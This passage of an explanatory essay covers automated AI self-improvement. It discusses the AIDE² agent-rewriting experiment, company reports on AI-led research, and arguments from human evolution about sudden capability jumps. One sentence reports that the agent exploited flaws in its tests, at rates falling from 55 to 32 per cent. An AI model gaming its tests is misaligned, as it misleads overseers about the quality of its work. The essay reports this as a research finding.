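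In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, about one every two hours. It accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because if all 100 versions had been equally good and their grades had differed only by luck, about four rewrites would still have set a new record on average.

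The tests that weren't used to choose the agents are much better evidence. The table compares the starting agent, the final agent and an agent developed over two years by engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE².

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, rating | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests, average percentile | 68 | 72 | 71 |
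| Research code, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting, gain in skill | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on every test, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which it exploited flaws in its tests fell from 55 to 32 per cent. One useful change was to switch among five search strategies instead of always editing the best program so far, which preserved more diverse designs. Another was to shorten the agent's prompts, which left more of the budget for trying things.

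AIDE² started with a simplified version of an agent that people had already built, and the engineers' own agent did all the rewriting, so AIDE² did not compress two years of engineering into eight days. The engineers' agent stayed the same throughout the main run, while the agent it was rewriting got better.

Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether an improved agent was also a better improver. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop for three new runs, and compared these with three runs led by the engineers' agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck, and more would have been too expensive. AIDE² therefore shows that automated improvement can work, but not that it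 speeds itself up.

### What the companies report

Most of the evidence from inside the large AI companies is self-reported, and outsiders can't easily check it. The fourfold productivity estimate for Claude, for example, comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project, a task closer to directing research than writing code is. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the project turned out, compared its answer with the researcher's choice. Claude's answer won 51 per cent of the time with the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent with the best model of April 2026. The improvement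 is informative, but the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when they had chosen badly.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). This shows that researchers rely on AI much more than they did, but spending doesn't measure research output.

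Anthropic has also estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet when the company assessed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress.

Output per person can rise a lot while the pace of progress rises much less. Under Forethought's median assumptions, quadrupling research labour without adding chips makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

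## Human evolution as evidence for rapid gains

Automated AI research is so new that nobody knows whether its gains will accelerate or fade. Human evolution is a much longer history of minds becoming more capable, and it produced a species that has been to the moon. Some writers infer from this history that small improvements in an AI system's design could also bring sudden, very large gains in ability.

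### The argument from human ancestors

The inference has four steps:

1. Brains grew quickly. Three million years ago *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking human ancestor, had a brain about a third the size of a modern human's. That was only 120,000 generations ago.
2. Abilities grew far more than brains did. Humans have writing, science and nuclear weapons. Chimpanzees, with brains a quarter to a third the size, have none of them.
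3. Fairly modest changes to a brain's design can therefore bring very large gains.
4. Natural selection found these changes through random mutation, so a designer who can predict what a change will do should find similar ones much sooner.

Fossil skulls leave little doubt that brains grew, but tripling in size over three million years is a rate of only about 0.4 darwins. Protein in the Illinois maize changed at more than 10,000 darwins, though rates measured over short periods usually look much faster. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information. Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their anatomy, but skulls don't preserve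 wiring, so it is hard to know how modest the changes to it were.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think few of these mutations built on one another. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3 per cent advantage and half a million individuals, this takes 875 generations. If each mutation became useful only after the previous one had spread, the 280,000 generations since the chimpanzee split would leave time for about 320 in a row. Many more could have spread at the same time if they didn't depend on each other.

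### Whether brains became harder to improve

Yudkowsky's main argument is that returns, meaning the ability added by each extra round of selection, did not steadily diminish as human brains evolved. He considers natural selection essentially constant over the history of mammals, with no innovation as fundamental as the much earlier origin of sex. If brains had become steadily harder to improve, a constant process should have made slower and slower progress. Yet by his dates, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. Brain size plotted against time rises in a straight line or curves slightly upwards.

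He also argues from the brain's energy use, about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should then favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Human ancestors evolved larger ones, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky admits that this doesn't show how much more. The returns may also have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now.

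Another explanation is that brains did become harder to improve, but selection on them became stronger. Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly did become stronger, because human ancestors increasingly competed by being clever. Thorstad criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for overlooking the same possibility in computing. Chip companies had increased their effort enormously while computer power steadily doubled, but Bostrom's model treated that effort as roughly constant, which would mean that improvement was getting easier.

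Yudkowsky replies that the returns to brain evolution can't have fallen very far, because a helpful mutation with a selective advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. Brain evolution would have nearly stopped if the typical advantage had dropped from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, because the chance of spreading would have dropped from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent and the mutations that did spread would have taken ten times as long.

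This argument is convincing about fitness, but fitness isn't the same as ability. Yudkowsky concedes that if people prefer the cleverest partner available, a tiny mental advantage could bring many extra children, and selection would keep favouring gains in intelligence even as they shrank. An AI system trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly cleverer than its rivals.

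### When evolution improves its own search

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that natural selection's method of search stayed the same. Experiments have shown that natural selection can improve it by favouring lineages that are better at producing useful variation, a capacity biologists call evolvability.

In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria from generation 500 of one of Lenski's populations. Some belonged to the line that later took over, and others to lines that died out. The eventual winners were less fit at that point, but when the researchers restarted evolution many times from each, the winners tended to improve more. Like Harris's programs with high lineage exponents, they succeeded because their descendants had more potential to improve.

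In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey made lineages of a soil bacterium switch repeatedly between two forms, and replaced lineages that failed with copies of those that succeeded. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, which made the switch easy.

So a process without foresight can get better at improving things, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping that AI systems can do the same. But evolvability also weakens the inference from fossils. If human ancestors were becoming better at evolving, brain size could have kept growing steadily even as brains became harder to improve. Nobody has shown that this happened. The soil bacteria got better at repeating a change that their ancestors had already made many times, which is very different from evolving a new ability such as language.

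### Better brains or accumulated culture

No single brain could build a nuclear weapon from scratch. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and they talk and write. Yudkowsky accepts that the more human success comes from these advantages, the less it comes from better brain design.

Hanson gives much of the credit for human gains to culture and the slow accumulation of small innovations. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this in 2008. Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better ones still. By 1968 his team had shown the public the first computer mouse, hypertext, and video conferencing. Yet these tools didn't make the team dramatically better at inventing tools. Engelbart lost most of his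 funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thinks bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

*How is this not a surface analogy?* replies that an AI system could rewrite the program that does its thinking, whereas Engelbart's team had the same brains throughout. This difference is important, but AI systems don't yet make full use of it. AIDE², for instance, changed only the code around its language model, which is closer to improving a person's tools than their brain.

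If culture made the difference, the gain might also be impossible to repeat, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may have barely started, because speech transfers little of what a person knows, while AI systems could copy complete skills. He also gives the counterargument that going from no transfer to 1 per cent might matter much more than going from 1 per cent to 99.

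### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope accepts that culture caused a sudden jump, and argues that this is why AI developers shouldn't expect a similar one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he supposes that a brain updates twice a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution updates the genome once. Before culture, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died.

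Suppose people then passed on one ten-thousandth of what they learned. If each brain update is worth at least one genetic update, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Nobody has measured how much a brain update is worth, so the figure only illustrates how much learning might have been lost before.

AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put a large amount of computation into one model and keep its weights, rather than training billions of short-lived models and deleting everything each one learned. They could somewhat reduce the computation they spend on experiments, but by nothing like a factor of a billion.

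Readers of Pope's post objected that many other animals also teach their young, so if passing on learning were enough, lions should have civilisations too. Copying accuracy may help explain why they don't, as Richard Ngo argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, using research by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 learners on average. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100. A species that copies slightly more accurately can therefore keep far more knowledge, and with enough accuracy it gains knowledge faster than it loses it.

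This supports Pope's account of human history, but it also shows how a gradual improvement in ability can have sudden effects. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of steps it completes before its first mistake from about 100 to about 1,000.

Another reader suggested that AI could still have its own version of the cultural jump if developers found a reliable way for language models to keep learning from their own work. The reader cited as a precedent AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which went from beginner to superhuman in days of self-play. A third reader replied that this would be just another improvement in algorithms, with no special reason to arrive suddenly. Pope thinks rapid progress is possible if AI systems do AI research or improve their own training data, but he argues that the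 evidence for it has to come from AI.

### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a different explanation for the human jump. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that natural selection put little pressure on chimpanzees to invent technology or accumulate culture, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Teaching, for example, benefits the group, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who may gain very little from it. Once selection began to favor those abilities, they could improve quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase fairly smoothly.

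Smooth progress could still be extremely fast. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. The disagreement is therefore about sudden jumps, and either side could be right even if AI compresses decades of progress into a few years.

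Ngo has doubts about both parts of Christiano's argument. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and only a 30 per cent chance that people continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. For example, researchers long dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also can't always select for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to predict text, in the hope that broader skills would follow.

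A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* defends Christiano by accepting that chimpanzees were probably a few simple changes away from culture, but asking whether human engineers would miss such changes in AI. Engineers seem unlikely to miss many in abilities that take little effort to measure, such as writing code that passes tests, but they could easily be surprised by abilities nobody was testing.

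### Is AI development a kind of evolution?

Like Christiano's objection, an argument by Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich depends on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they compare AI development to domestication. AI systems vary, and developers copy the successful ones, so the process meets a minimal definition of natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. Developers choose models for traits that people want, much as breeders choose docile cattle.

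Domestication can be fast, but its direction depends on the breeder. Dogs, for instance, have smaller brains than wolves of the same body size. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry more about ecosystems with no breeder. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that compete and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous.

We can't use human evolution to estimate how fast AI capabilities would improve, with or without a breeder directing selection. With a breeder, the speed depends on what the breeder can measure and how long the measurement takes. Without one, selection would favour whatever spreads the most copies, and intelligence is only one way to do that, since bacteria reproduce very successfully without it.

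The argument from human ancestors can still hold despite these objections. It depends only on engineers being able to search at least as well as natural selection did, which is a weaker claim than that AI development is evolution.

### From a possible path to a speed

Natural selection turned apes into humans through small genetic changes, so at least one path between them had no insurmountable barrier. The later part of this evolution probably didn't depend on extraordinary luck. Yudkowsky argues that the transition from *Australopithecus* to modern humans happened too quickly to have been one of the hard steps in Carter's model.

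Yudkowsky thinks engineers should find every part of the path easier than natural selection did. If they took 80 years to build an AI system equivalent to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to reach human level, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach modern humans. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have.

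But the order of difficulty has so far been different for engineers than for evolution. Engineers have made freely rotating wheels for thousands of years, while evolution has produced them only a handful of times. Yet Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating machine, although every bacterium can replicate itself. Some human abilities could similarly be easy for an AI system and others very hard, regardless of the order in which they evolved.

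The evolutionary record also stops at humans. Thorstad makes a related objection to Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent systems will always be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that the mathematician Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that one success at the beginning of a field doesn't show that progress will continue after researchers have used up the easy ideas. Human evolution provides evidence over a longer period than Turing's career, but none of it is about intelligence above human level. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why improvement would suddenly become harder just above that level. That makes an immediate halt unlikely, but it doesn't establish how far progress would go.

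Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. How disappointing these gains are depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess program that gains 400 rating points should outscore its old version ten to one, and another 400 points would raise that ratio to a hundred to one. The same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning. We have no comparable measure for human ancestors, so we can't tell whether their intelligence grew linearly, even if their brain size did.

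Suppose it did, and suppose ability is proportional to the total work that has gone into improving it. Natural selection supplied that work at a steady rate, so ability rose steadily. Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that does this work on itself, which none of our ancestors could do. If it works at a rate proportional to its ability, its ability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. That corresponds to returns to research of r = 1, the boundary between doubling times that shrink and doubling times that lengthen. If ability instead rises with the square root of the work, the same feedback produces linear growth.

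Even in the exponential case, the doubling time depends on how much an AI system can improve itself with a given amount of work. Ten doublings would take ten months if each took a month, or a century if each took a decade, and the fossil record is equally consistent with both.
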